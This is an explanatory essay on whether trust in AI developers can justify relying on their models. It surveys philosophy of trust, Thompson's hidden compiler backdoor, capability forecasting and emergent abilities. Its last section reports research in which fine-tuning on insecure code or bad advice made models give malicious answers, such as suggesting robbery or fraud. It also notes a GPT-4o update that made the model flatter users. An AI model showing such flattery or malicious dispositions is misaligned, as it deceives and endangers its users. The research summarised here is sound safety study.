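# Trusting AI through its developers when they cannot predict or control their models

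## What it means to trust an AI system through its makers

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of its own once AI systems began to help with medical diagnosis, lending and driving. People who depend on such a system can seldom check its work, so they take a risk whenever they act on its output. In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", applying the word to the technology as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Several philosophers objected that technology is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) takes his criticism as its starting point.

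Most of the objectors accept the use of AI. They hold that we can rely on an AI system but not trust it, and that our trust should go to the people who make it and put it to use. The maker is usually a developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which trains a model (the program at the core of the system) and decides on its release and updates. The proposal is attractive because a company can make promises, explain itself and pay damages, while a model can do none of this itself. But it assumes that the developer understands and controls the model well enough for trust in the company to justify reliance on the product. That assumption is in doubt, because developers cannot fully predict or explain what current models do.

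### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will do a certain thing, as we do with seat belts, heating systems and the habits of strangers. Philosophers usually take trust to be reliance plus something more, and most trace the distinction to Annette Baier, who argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust a person is to depend on that person's good will. Trust can therefore be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have wronged them, because they were counting on his habit and not on any regard he had for them.

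Baier's example of a shop comes closer to the situation of someone who buys from a company. After a poisoner has tampered with the food on the shelves, customers may have nowhere else to go. They still rely on the shop, its new security guards and the shopkeeper's interest in his profits, though they no longer trust as they did. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, at least while that wish doesn't cost him his profits. Dependence on a company often mixes reliance and trust in this way, and a customer may not know how much of it is trust until the company's interest in profit conflicts with its concern for customers.

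Later writers tend to shorten the test to "trust can be betrayed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", and argues that the omitted words matter. A goalkeeper whose defender misses the ball has reason to feel let down, and so does a journal editor whose author never delivers a promised article. Neither has been betrayed, because betrayal presupposes a tie of loyalty. If the author writes the article but sends it to a rival journal, the editor has been betrayed. Few customers have a tie of loyalty with a software company, so a company that breaks its word has probably let them down rather than betrayed them. The test depends on whether the customers have a complaint against someone or merely bad luck. Trust, then, is reliance on someone whom we can hold to account and who can betray us or at least let us down.

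How much trust adds to reliance is disputed. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". On thin accounts, this factor is slight or absent, and trusting someone means estimating how likely they are to perform and weighing the benefits and drawbacks of depending on them. Thick accounts require the trusted party to have good will, a commitment or a moral obligation. Thin accounts apply easily to machines but struggle to explain why we blame someone who breaches our trust but don't blame a battery for going flat. Thick accounts can explain the blame, but they imply that machines cannot be trusted in this sense.

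This disagreement is partly about words. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues against the majority that people do trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight. Zanotti and colleagues observe that the matter is hard to settle by comparing definitions, because philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust. The thick sense of trust is still the one that matters here. Everyone accepts that we can rely on machines, but the proposal to trust their makers instead depends on the idea that somebody can owe us something.

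### The case against trusting the system itself

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the most systematic version of the argument. Ryan says that anyone who trusts another party to do something is confident that it will happen, believes the other party is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it does not happen. AI can meet all three conditions. A passenger may be confident in a self-driving car, believe it is competent, and stand to lose a great deal if it fails.

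Ryan argues that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. On what Ryan calls the affective account, the one we trust must be moved by the fact that we are counting on them. An AI system can imitate an emotional reaction, but in Ryan's view nothing matters to it, so our dependence cannot move it. On the normative account, the one we trust must be someone we can appropriately blame, and Ryan denies that a machine can bear responsibility. The rational account treats trust as only a prediction of performance. Ryan denies that this is trust at all, and borrows an example from Nancy Potter in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well solely because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and rely on it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan would therefore drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI".

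One of Ryan's cases fits recent systems less well. Herman Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light although his wife urgently needs a hospital. Tavani feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no freedom to act otherwise. Programmers do not write such a rule for every situation that a trained model meets. Ryan's conclusion still holds, because the absence of a written rule is far from free choice, but we lose the reassurance that each of the machine's decisions traces back to a decision by its programmers.

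Ryan also has a practical worry that talk of trustworthy machines lets companies avoid responsibility. Ryan grants that AI often surprises its creators but insists that they remain responsible for the harm it causes, like any firm that puts a product on the market. Buechner and Tavani use the auction site eBay to argue that trust can extend to a whole network of people and machines. Ryan argues instead that eBay's users rely on the website and its recommendation algorithms, but trust the company and the people who work there. On this view, when AI harms someone, the breach of trust is committed by the developers or users who failed to put adequate procedures in place, not by the system. But Ryan is too quick to assume that adequate procedures exist. A company may be responsible for a harm it had no means of preventing. Customers who trusted it to prevent that harm would then have expected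 too much, even though they would be right to blame the company.

Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. Drawing on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, he argues that depending on others makes us vulnerable, and that trust reduces this vulnerability because people can respond to it. In a plainer summary for a philosophy blog, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, he writes that a trustworthy friend keeps a secret partly because we trust her to, whereas counting on a car doesn't make it less likely to break down. Similarly, YouTube's algorithm doesn't make better recommendations to people who trust it.

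The appeal to function lets him explain why we can trust hospitals and dogs and still be strict about machines. Hospitals and dogs can respond to our trust. A hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care. For the same reason, he directs trust and blame at developers, and at the people and institutions that use AI on others, because they can respond to both. Blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn, by contrast, has no effect on the next route.

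Chatbots complicate the comparison with cars because someone who types "I am counting on you" may well get a different answer from someone who does not. Pepijn Al could reply that the chatbot is responding to the words and not to anyone's dependence. That seems right, but it is harder to demonstrate for a chatbot than for a car. His positive proposal also leaves open whether trust makes the user less vulnerable. Trust may move a company's staff to try harder, but this reduces the user's vulnerability only if their effort changes how the system behaves.

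Others accept that people can trust the system itself. Some credit it with a minimal kind of agency, some count reliance without monitoring as trust, and some, such as Zanotti and colleagues, define a separate notion of trust for AI. Even these views leave open what the user's confidence in a company contributes.

### Trust by proxy

Proxy trust is relying on an AI system because one trusts the people or company that made it. The name adapts a phrase from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), a computer science paper that tries to define trust between a user and a model precisely enough to measure it. In the paper's account, trust always concerns a "contract", something specific that the system is supposed to do, such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race. This idea comes from Katherine Hawley, who describes trust as an expectation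 that someone will keep a commitment. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user trusts the model if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it might fail.

They call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test for this by measuring how much people trust a model, secretly making the model worse, and measuring again. If trust falls, it depended to that extent on the model's trustworthiness. If trust does not change, something else was causing it, such as a well-designed screen. The screen and the model may both be good because the company had a large budget, but a user who judges by the screen will not notice when the model gets worse.

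Jacovi and colleagues briefly discuss trust in an AI system's developers near the end of their paper. People who suffer discrimination, for example, may have more reason to trust AI tools from teams that represent them. The paper describes this as interpersonal trust "by proxy" and leaves it outside its model. It calls the question of whether such trust is warranted ill-defined, because whether a person proves trustworthy depends on intentions and luck as well as ability. Someone who fully meant to keep a promise may fail to because they catch a cold. A machine, they say, has no intentions and has well-defined capabilities, so a stricter standard can apply to it.

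If a user relies on a model solely because of the company's name, replacing it with a worse one under the same name would not change her attitude until the failures affected her. Her trust is in the company's reputation and extends to the model only as far as that reputation does.

Trust in a developer could be tied to trust in its model by a premise that Jacovi and colleagues state in passing, that a developer's intent shows in what the model is capable of. This is plausible enough for a credit-scoring tool, one of their examples, because the task is narrow and the developer can measure the results. It is much less certain for a model that answers questions on any subject. Durán and Pozzi raise the same difficulty for Margit Sutrop's view that talk of trusting AI is talk of trusting those who develop, deploy and use it. When a system learns and adapts, they argue, it is not always clear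 how far its engineers can foresee the behaviour that a user would experience as a breach of trust.

Proxy trust differs from taking an expert's word about a system, because a company's honesty or good intentions are facts about the company rather than the system. Jacovi and colleagues also use the word "proxy" for the expert case, in which someone who has examined a model's reasoning or behaviour can give other people grounds for trusting it. Developers who publish test results for their own models are both the company being trusted and the expert reporting on the system, so a reader has to ask separately whether the company is honest and whether the tests were any good.

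### Why AI is an awkward case

The intentions of a kettle's or a car's maker reach the customer fairly directly, because engineers specify what the product should do and the factory builds it to do that. Instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line, AI developers run a training process that adjusts a vast set of internal numbers in response to data, and then test the result. They may serve the same model to millions of people, so a single flaw can appear in many places at once. They can also change the model remotely after people have come to depend on it. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman's remark that after every upgrade of his word processor, his trust in many of its functions becomes tentative again. Hoffman at least knew about the upgrade, which a model's users may not. A model with access to tools such as a web browser or an email account can also act as well as advise,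 so it can overstep its task in a way that a kettle cannot. Baier describes a babysitter who oversteps hers by deciding that the nursery would look better in purple and painting it. However kind her motives, she has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her.

### Three ways proxy trust can fail

The literature has no settled names for the ways trust in a maker can fail to support reliance on its product, so the labels "misdirected", "unwarranted" and "uninformative" are this report's own.

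Proxy trust is misdirected when nobody can receive it. Suppose someone buys an old electric heater at a flea market because he recognises the brand. The manufacturer closed decades ago, and the stallholder will be gone by evening. The buyer may feel that he is trusting the manufacturer, but no one is left who could respond to his trust or take responsibility if the heater caused a fire.

Trust in an AI system through its maker is unwarranted when the maker exists and is willing, but cannot deliver what the customer expects. A conscientious dog breeder can choose healthy parents, raise the litter well and be truthful about both, but no breeder can ensure that a puppy will never bite a child. A family that expects this has misjudged what a breeder can do, not the breeder's character. Jacovi and colleagues use "unwarranted" in a different sense, which concerns what causes the trust.

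Proxy trust is uninformative when even favorable facts about the maker are weak evidence about the product in hand. A wine estate may deserve its reputation and have done everything right with a particular bottle. But if the bottle has since spent ten summers in a hot attic, the label no longer gives the drinker much reason to expect good wine, and she would learn more by tasting it.

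## How trust in a maker carries over to its product

### Bridges and clocks

In ordinary life, trust in makers usually serves people well. A driver crossing a bridge has not checked the steel or the calculations, and probably wouldn't know how to. She counts on the bridge to hold, but if she trusts anyone, it is the engineers and builders responsible for it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports this as the accepted view among philosophers who write about trust and knowledge. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, calls the relationship linear but indirect, since we rely directly on the bridge and the engineers "stand behind" it.

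The driver has probably never met these engineers, so her trust needs a basis other than acquaintance. Goldberg (2020) offers one in *Epistemically engineered environments*. He focuses mainly on instruments that people use to find things out, such as clocks, but notes that the point holds for technologies generally. An instrument has no responsibilities, but it is "the designed product of a good deal of epistemic work" by people who do. Its users are entitled to expect those people to have made it reliable and possible to read correctly, even if they don't know who the designers were. Someone familiar with how her society makes and uses clocks can infer that the clockmaker probably followed the norms of the trade, much as someone familiar with used-car dealers can judge how far to believe one she has just met.

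Goldberg argues that when someone reads the wrong time from a faulty clock, whether her belief was justified depends on whether the fault reflects a failure by the designers and manufacturers to provide something she was entitled to expect of them. If it doesn't, she has had bad luck but has no complaint against them. The same may go for maintenance. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, a man looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Goldberg thinks that if people in the man's society can expect somebody to keep the clocks wound, the neglect may count against his belief even though it is true.

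Dixon (2025), in *Towards informational social epistemology*, objects to placing all of this on designers and manufacturers. Search engines and algorithms shape what people come to know, and Dixon proposes treating them as "artificial epistemic agents" that are accountable for their effects but not responsible for them, because they have no intentions. People hold the technology accountable by evaluating its outputs against the norms for good information and improving it where it falls short. That is a good reason to examine the product as well as its maker. But a search engine cannot owe anyone an improvement, so the responsibility stays with its designers and manufacturers, where Goldberg places it.

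### Instruments that their users do not understand

Scientists need more from the makers of their instruments, because other people will build on their results. Koskinen starts from research teams in which no member could vouch for the whole result. A biologist who cannot check her statistician's work has to trust that he was neither careless nor dishonest. Many philosophers conclude that science needs trust in the thick sense. They have written much less about instruments, so Koskinen reconstructs the rule that their view implies. Under this rule, a scientist may rely on an instrument she does not understand as long as someone trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it.

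Each part of the rule is necessary. An engineer may understand a microscope perfectly and still have faked its calibration. An honest head of laboratory may take responsibility for a machine that nobody there understands, in which case his honesty gives little reason to trust its readings. The trust also covers more than accuracy. The designers of a medical test must choose how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer cases of disease, and whoever uses the test relies on them to choose decently.

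This trust does not have to be blind. Scientific communities train their members, review one another's work and expect researchers to keep records that others can check later. Koskinen also discusses Ronald Giere's example of the Hubble space telescope, a system of many instruments and people. Giere argued that when something goes wrong with it, we can usually find out which equipment is faulty and who is doing their job badly. A user's ignorance does no harm in such a system because other people have the knowledge she lacks, and she could take a course or ask them. Koskinen concludes that AI is an exception, since its developers do not fully understand it either.

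Scientists seldom rely on an instrument's record alone, and Duede (2022) explains why in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*. They trust a mercury thermometer because of a physical law, and a computer simulation because of the theory behind its procedure. A user who ignores the maker and goes only by a product's record can miss the product's limits. For example, a thermometer's maker knows that mercury freezes at about 39 degrees below zero, but a user could not learn this from ten thousand correct readings in a kitchen.

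Duede argues that a good record is also not enough reason to trust deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. Models that score equally well in testing can behave very differently in use, and events too rare to show up in a test may be fairly common in the world. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but on grounds that differ from those for trusting either an instrument or an expert.

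### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued in his lecture for the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, that being able to read a program's code does not remove the need to trust its maker. In the subtitle of *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he asks how far we should trust a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses (harmful functions hidden in it), and suggests that "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

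Thompson's argument depends on the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. He first altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration. But each new compiler is translated by an existing one, so he added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler was translating a compiler and inserted both alterations into the result. After translating this version once and installing it, he could delete both alterations from the source code. The source code of both programs would then show nothing unusual, but every new copy of the compiler would still contain the alterations, and every new copy of the login program would still accept his password. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code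 that you did not totally create yourself", especially, he added, code from companies that employ people like him.

The lecture makes a strong case for caring about people's character, because reading the source code would not have exposed the trap. It also shows a weakness in the advice to trust the authors. If an honest programmer rewrites the login program and compiles it with Thompson's compiler, her users are right to trust her, but Thompson can still log in to their machines. Her honesty protects her users only if the people who made her tools were honest too.

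Still, Thompson knew about this trap because he had put it there, and he could have taken it out, so a user who could trust everyone involved would have been safe. A trained model can have a flaw that nobody put there, so the honesty of everyone who worked on it makes deliberate sabotage unlikely but does not rule out such a flaw.

### Two targets of trust and four conditions

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) explain in more detail how trust in an AI system depends on its developer. All six work for Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so they are writing about trust in companies like their own employer. They discuss assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as organising a birthday party and paying for the venue from the user's bank account. They describe their account as speculative because assistants this capable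 did not exist when they wrote.

A user's trust, they argue, has two targets, the assistant and its developer. With each of them she can ask about competence, meaning whether it has the skills or capabilities the task calls for, and about alignment, meaning whether it fits her values and interests. The two targets and two dimensions give four conditions for justified trust:

| | Competence | Alignment |
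|---|---|---|
| Assistant | a.1: it has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do | a.2: it is aligned with users' values and interests |
| Developer | b.1: it has the competence to develop an assistant that meets a.1 | b.2: it has the competence, motives and commitments to develop an assistant that meets a.2 |

Condition b.2 requires more than good intentions. One of their examples is an assistant that books holidays and favours airlines and hotels that have paid the developer. It works as designed, and the fault lies in the developer's motives. Another is a medical assistant trained on Reddit posts in which non-experts discuss their health. Its developer may sincerely want to help patients, but its advice is likely to be compelling but unsafe. A user who sees only a confident recommendation cannot tell which of these faults, if any, lies behind it.

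Manzini and colleagues say that an assistant is trustworthy if it meets a.1 and a.2, and that it can meet them only if its developer meets b.1 and b.2. A careless company might still produce a good assistant by luck, so the claim that b.1 and b.2 are necessary is best taken to mean that without them nobody has grounds to count on the assistant.

The paper's own account of what can go wrong shows that the developer conditions are not sufficient. AI systems can act against their developers' intentions. New abilities may appear abruptly as models grow, though researchers dispute how often this happens. Some behaviour appears only when somebody tries an unusual input. No developer can anticipate everything that millions of people will ask for, or what will happen when two assistants compete for the same concert tickets. Even a skilled and well-meaning developer can run into any of these problems.

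One could define competence so that a developer whose assistant misbehaves does not count as competent. The developer conditions would then guarantee the assistant conditions, but the user could no longer judge the developer's competence from its staff, methods and past products. She would first have to know how the new assistant behaves, which trusting the developer was supposed to spare her from finding out.

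Manzini and colleagues accept that a user can reasonably trust an assistant and still be mistaken. Trust may be justified because the trusted party is trustworthy, or because the evidence available to the user supports it. They ask for evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and the outside bodies that oversee both, though they think this evidence can only signal that an assistant is trustworthy, not prove it.

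### What the maker must have

Together, the accounts above imply that trust in a maker can justify relying on its product only if the maker has foresight, understanding, constancy, control and answerability. Honesty and good will are clearly not enough. The list and its order are this report's own.

Foresight means knowing before release roughly what a product will do when people use it. Bridge engineers, for example, calculate how much weight a bridge can carry and post a limit. Condition b.1 depends on foresight, because a developer that cannot predict what an assistant will do cannot tell whether it has built the one it intended.

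A maker can have foresight about a product without understanding why it behaves as it does. Brewers could predict fermentation long before anyone knew what yeast was, but when a batch went sour, they had little idea what had gone wrong or whether the next one would go the same way. Koskinen's rule requires someone who can answer such questions about an instrument.

A maker knows its product only as it was when the maker last examined it, so trust in the maker carries over to the product only if the product stays the same or the maker tells users what has changed. Goldberg holds that we are entitled to expect someone to have told us about any innovation that affects how we use an instrument.

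Control is the ability to keep the product to its task and to stop it when it deviates. It matters far more for an assistant with access to a bank account than for a bridge, which does not act on its own. Manzini and colleagues mention two forms of control: pauses in which the user reviews and authorises the assistant's actions, and a complete ban on certain actions.

Answerability means having to explain, repair and compensate when something goes wrong. It corresponds to the part of Koskinen's rule about taking responsibility, and to the complaint that Goldberg's user has against a clockmaker who fell short. A company that pays for its failures has a reason to work on the other four conditions, but it can pay without meeting them, just as an insurer can compensate a family for a flooded house without controlling the river.

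All five conditions usually hold for a bridge, so nobody needs to tell them apart. When one is missing, proxy trust fails in a way that depends on which one it is. Without answerability, proxy trust is misdirected. Without foresight, understanding or control, it may be unwarranted. Without constancy, it may be uninformative, because what customers know about the maker's care may be true only of an earlier version of the product.

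### An invented example in numbers

A small calculation shows how much a maker's good character is worth to someone deciding whether to rely on its product. All the figures are invented. Let T stand for "the maker is trustworthy", meaning honest, careful and as skilled as its field allows, and let G stand for "the system behaves acceptably". The user does not know whether T is true, so her probability for G is an average of two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is:

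P(G) = P(G|T) × P(T) + P(G|not T) × (1 − P(T))

Here P(G|T) is the probability that the system behaves acceptably if the maker is trustworthy, and P(G|not T) is the same probability if the maker is not.

If trustworthy makers have firm control over their products, P(G|T) might be 0.99 and P(G|not T) 0.60. A user who gives the maker an even chance of being trustworthy would then put the probability that the system will behave acceptably at 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.795. If she then learns good things about the company and raises P(T) to 0.9, that probability rises to 0.951, and the risk of failure falls from about one in five to one in twenty.

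If even trustworthy makers have little control over what they make, and P(G|T) is only 0.70, the same inquiry into the same company raises P(G) from 0.65 to 0.69.

In the second case, the user can hope for less safety, and learning about the maker helps her less. Even if she were certain that the maker was trustworthy, the level of safety she could hope for would not exceed 0.70. Her inquiry raises P(T) by 0.4, and her gain is that rise multiplied by the difference between P(G|T) and P(G|not T). That difference falls from 0.39 in the first case to 0.10 in the second, so her gain falls from 0.156 to 0.04.

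The level and the value of knowing the maker need not fall together, as two further cases show:

| Case | P(G) if the maker is trustworthy | P(G) if it is not | P(G) when P(T) is 0.5 | P(G) when P(T) is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.951 |
| Weak grip | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Strict inspection | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| Difficult product | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.635 |

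Under strict inspection, even a bad maker has to sell a sound product, so the user can rely on the product even though the maker's character is uninformative. With the difficult product, the maker's character is highly informative and inquiring into it is more useful than in any other case, but she still faces a risk of more than one in three. Her trust would be unwarranted if she expected a trustworthy maker to deliver near-certain safety there.

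The same figures imply how much a system's failure should lower a user's trust in the company. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, a review of writing on the subject, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) report that trust in a system depends partly or wholly on how trustworthy the organisation behind it seems, and is not simply a proxy for trust in its developers. They also report that people who lose trust in an algorithm may lose trust in the organisation. How reasonable this is depends on how much control the maker has over the system. A user might start with P(T) at 0.5 and then see the system fail. If trustworthy makers have firm control, failures come almost entirely from untrustworthy ones, and by Bayes' rule her P(T) should drop to about 0.02. If their control is weak, it should drop only to about 0.43. When good makers often fail too, a failure is poor evidence that a maker is bad,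 so customers lose one of their usual ways of finding out whom to avoid.

All of this concerns reliance and leaves out the moral side of trust. The arithmetic would work just as well if T stood for "the factory is in Denmark" and Danish factories made better products, even though a factory's location creates no obligation to its customers. Suppose two companies sell systems that behave acceptably 70 per cent of the time, and one tells its customers so while the other advertises 99 per cent. The two systems fail equally often, but only the second company's customers can say that it deceived them.

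## What developers fail to foresee before release

Trust in a maker can justify relying on its product only if the maker can foresee how the product will behave. AI developers can predict a model's average training error fairly accurately. They are less good at predicting which tasks it will manage, and worst at predicting its dispositions, such as whether it will be honest or stay within the task it was given. Customers never see the training error, and much of what they rely on is the model's honesty and restraint.

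### Loss, capabilities and dispositions

A language model learns by repeatedly guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it guesses. If the model gave the correct token probability p, the loss for that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compares these three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. Increasing them together improves the result in proportion, but a shortage of one limits the benefit of adding the others. The curve is a power law, so it becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.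 A company can fit the line to small, cheap models and predict a large model's loss before paying to build it. Ganguli and colleagues think this predictability is one reason companies built large models so quickly.

Developers can predict a model's loss more easily than what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and any single task is a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent right.

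A capability can also go unnoticed because nobody has tried the input that reveals it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had adapted GPT-3 for it, but players found that the right inputs would get the model to discuss any subject. The makers had in effect given players access to all of GPT-3.

A disposition is what a model tends to do with its capabilities. A model that can identify dangerous drug combinations can still give a plausible wrong answer, and a test of its medical knowledge does not show which answer a patient will get. Researchers can score capabilities against an answer key, but honesty has to hold in situations that nobody can list in advance. Training aimed at something else can also weaken honesty, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o led it to flatter users. Researchers have no curve that predicts honesty as dependably as the one for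 loss.

### The dispute over emergent capabilities

Sudden gains like the one in GPT-3's arithmetic soon became known as emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results, and collects dozens of examples. Typically, models of many sizes do no better than guessing, while models above a certain size do much better.

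In one case, experts misjudged what was holding a model back. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, so the obstacle had apparently been size.

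In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Researchers usually count a sum as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each of them right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵, while the average number of wrong digits is 5 × (1 − p). With invented values for four models of increasing size, this gives:

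| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole sum right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from one model to the next, but the share of sums that are entirely correct barely rises at first and then jumps. In a test of 100 sums, the smallest model would most likely get none right and seem unable to add.

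Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against GPT-3's own answers to four-digit additions and two-digit multiplications. When they counted how many tokens were wrong in each answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the claimed examples, and found that more than 92 per cent of those examples used one of two all-or-nothing scores.

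The choice of score does not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of exam questions to test models during training, scoring them by the probability they gave to the right answer. That score can rise gradually, but improvement still began only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that the choice of score explains only some reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in scores that can rise gradually and in models' internal representations.

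The dispute matters less to users than to scientists. A bookkeeper cannot use a sum with only four of its five digits correct, so for her a useful model arrives suddenly even if the digits improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is more helpful to developers, who could foresee such a jump if they tracked the right score. But Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of the tasks was improving while the usual scores stayed flat, and they could not use this to predict the model size at which those scores would rise. Developers also cannot track scores for a capability that nobody has thought of.

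### Forecasting capabilities in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made some capabilities easier to forecast. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law in computing power when researchers hold other conditions steady. Accuracy is harder to predict after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Post-training can bring out latent abilities, so two models trained with similar amounts of computing power may perform very differently. The assistants that customers use have gone through post-training, so their performance is harder to forecast than that of the models they were built from.

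Developers can also do better than extrapolating from loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used loss to predict how a varied group of models would rank in performance. The predicted ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the paper's alternative measures reached 0.81. Those measures also predicted accuracy in training runs with up to 18 times as much computing power, with about half the error of existing methods.

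A more ambitious approach is to look inside a model for early signs of a capability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of public models that suddenly learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came before. A component that attends to the previous token grew stronger well before the copying began. This would give a developer warning, but the models studied had at most 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of the largest GPT-3, and the researchers knew from earlier work which component to watch.

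Current language models are not much help with forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked several, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to predict how scores would change during a run. Overall, none beat the simple guess that the score would stay at its latest value. Where scores had stopped rising, the models predicted gains that did not occur. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full background to a run, rather than the score curve alone, increased its error by 27 per cent.

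### Emergent misalignment

These forecasts all concern capabilities that someone has already named and can score. A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues showed how far a model's dispositions can shift when nobody is trying to change them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which they called "emergent misalignment".

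In tests by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about a fifth of the time, a result they described as unexpected. A later version of the paper in *Nature* reports rates of up to half for some models. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did a model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change.

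Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also trained the model on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then gave it 44 prompts designed to draw out misaligned answers. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

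Researchers also found emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers instead of examples to imitate. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers in one field made it misaligned in others. This counts against the idea that models trained on bad examples become misaligned merely by picking up malice from the wording.

Wang and colleagues explain why the effect is surprising. People would describe the training as teaching the model to write insecure code, but the result as making it generally evil. Someone checking the training data for risks would probably have worried about unsafe code, and would have had little reason to ask the model how to make money quickly.

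They think the model had already learned to represent many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened the kind that would give such answers. To test this, they used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features. One feature seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. Some of the reasoning models also produced the phrase "bad boy persona" while working out an answer.

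Later studies support much of this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. They searched a million web documents for text connected with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the relevant structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it more likely to be a cause of the misalignment than a side effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that harmful training may damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It leaves open whether the assistant could shift towards a harmful character without that damage.

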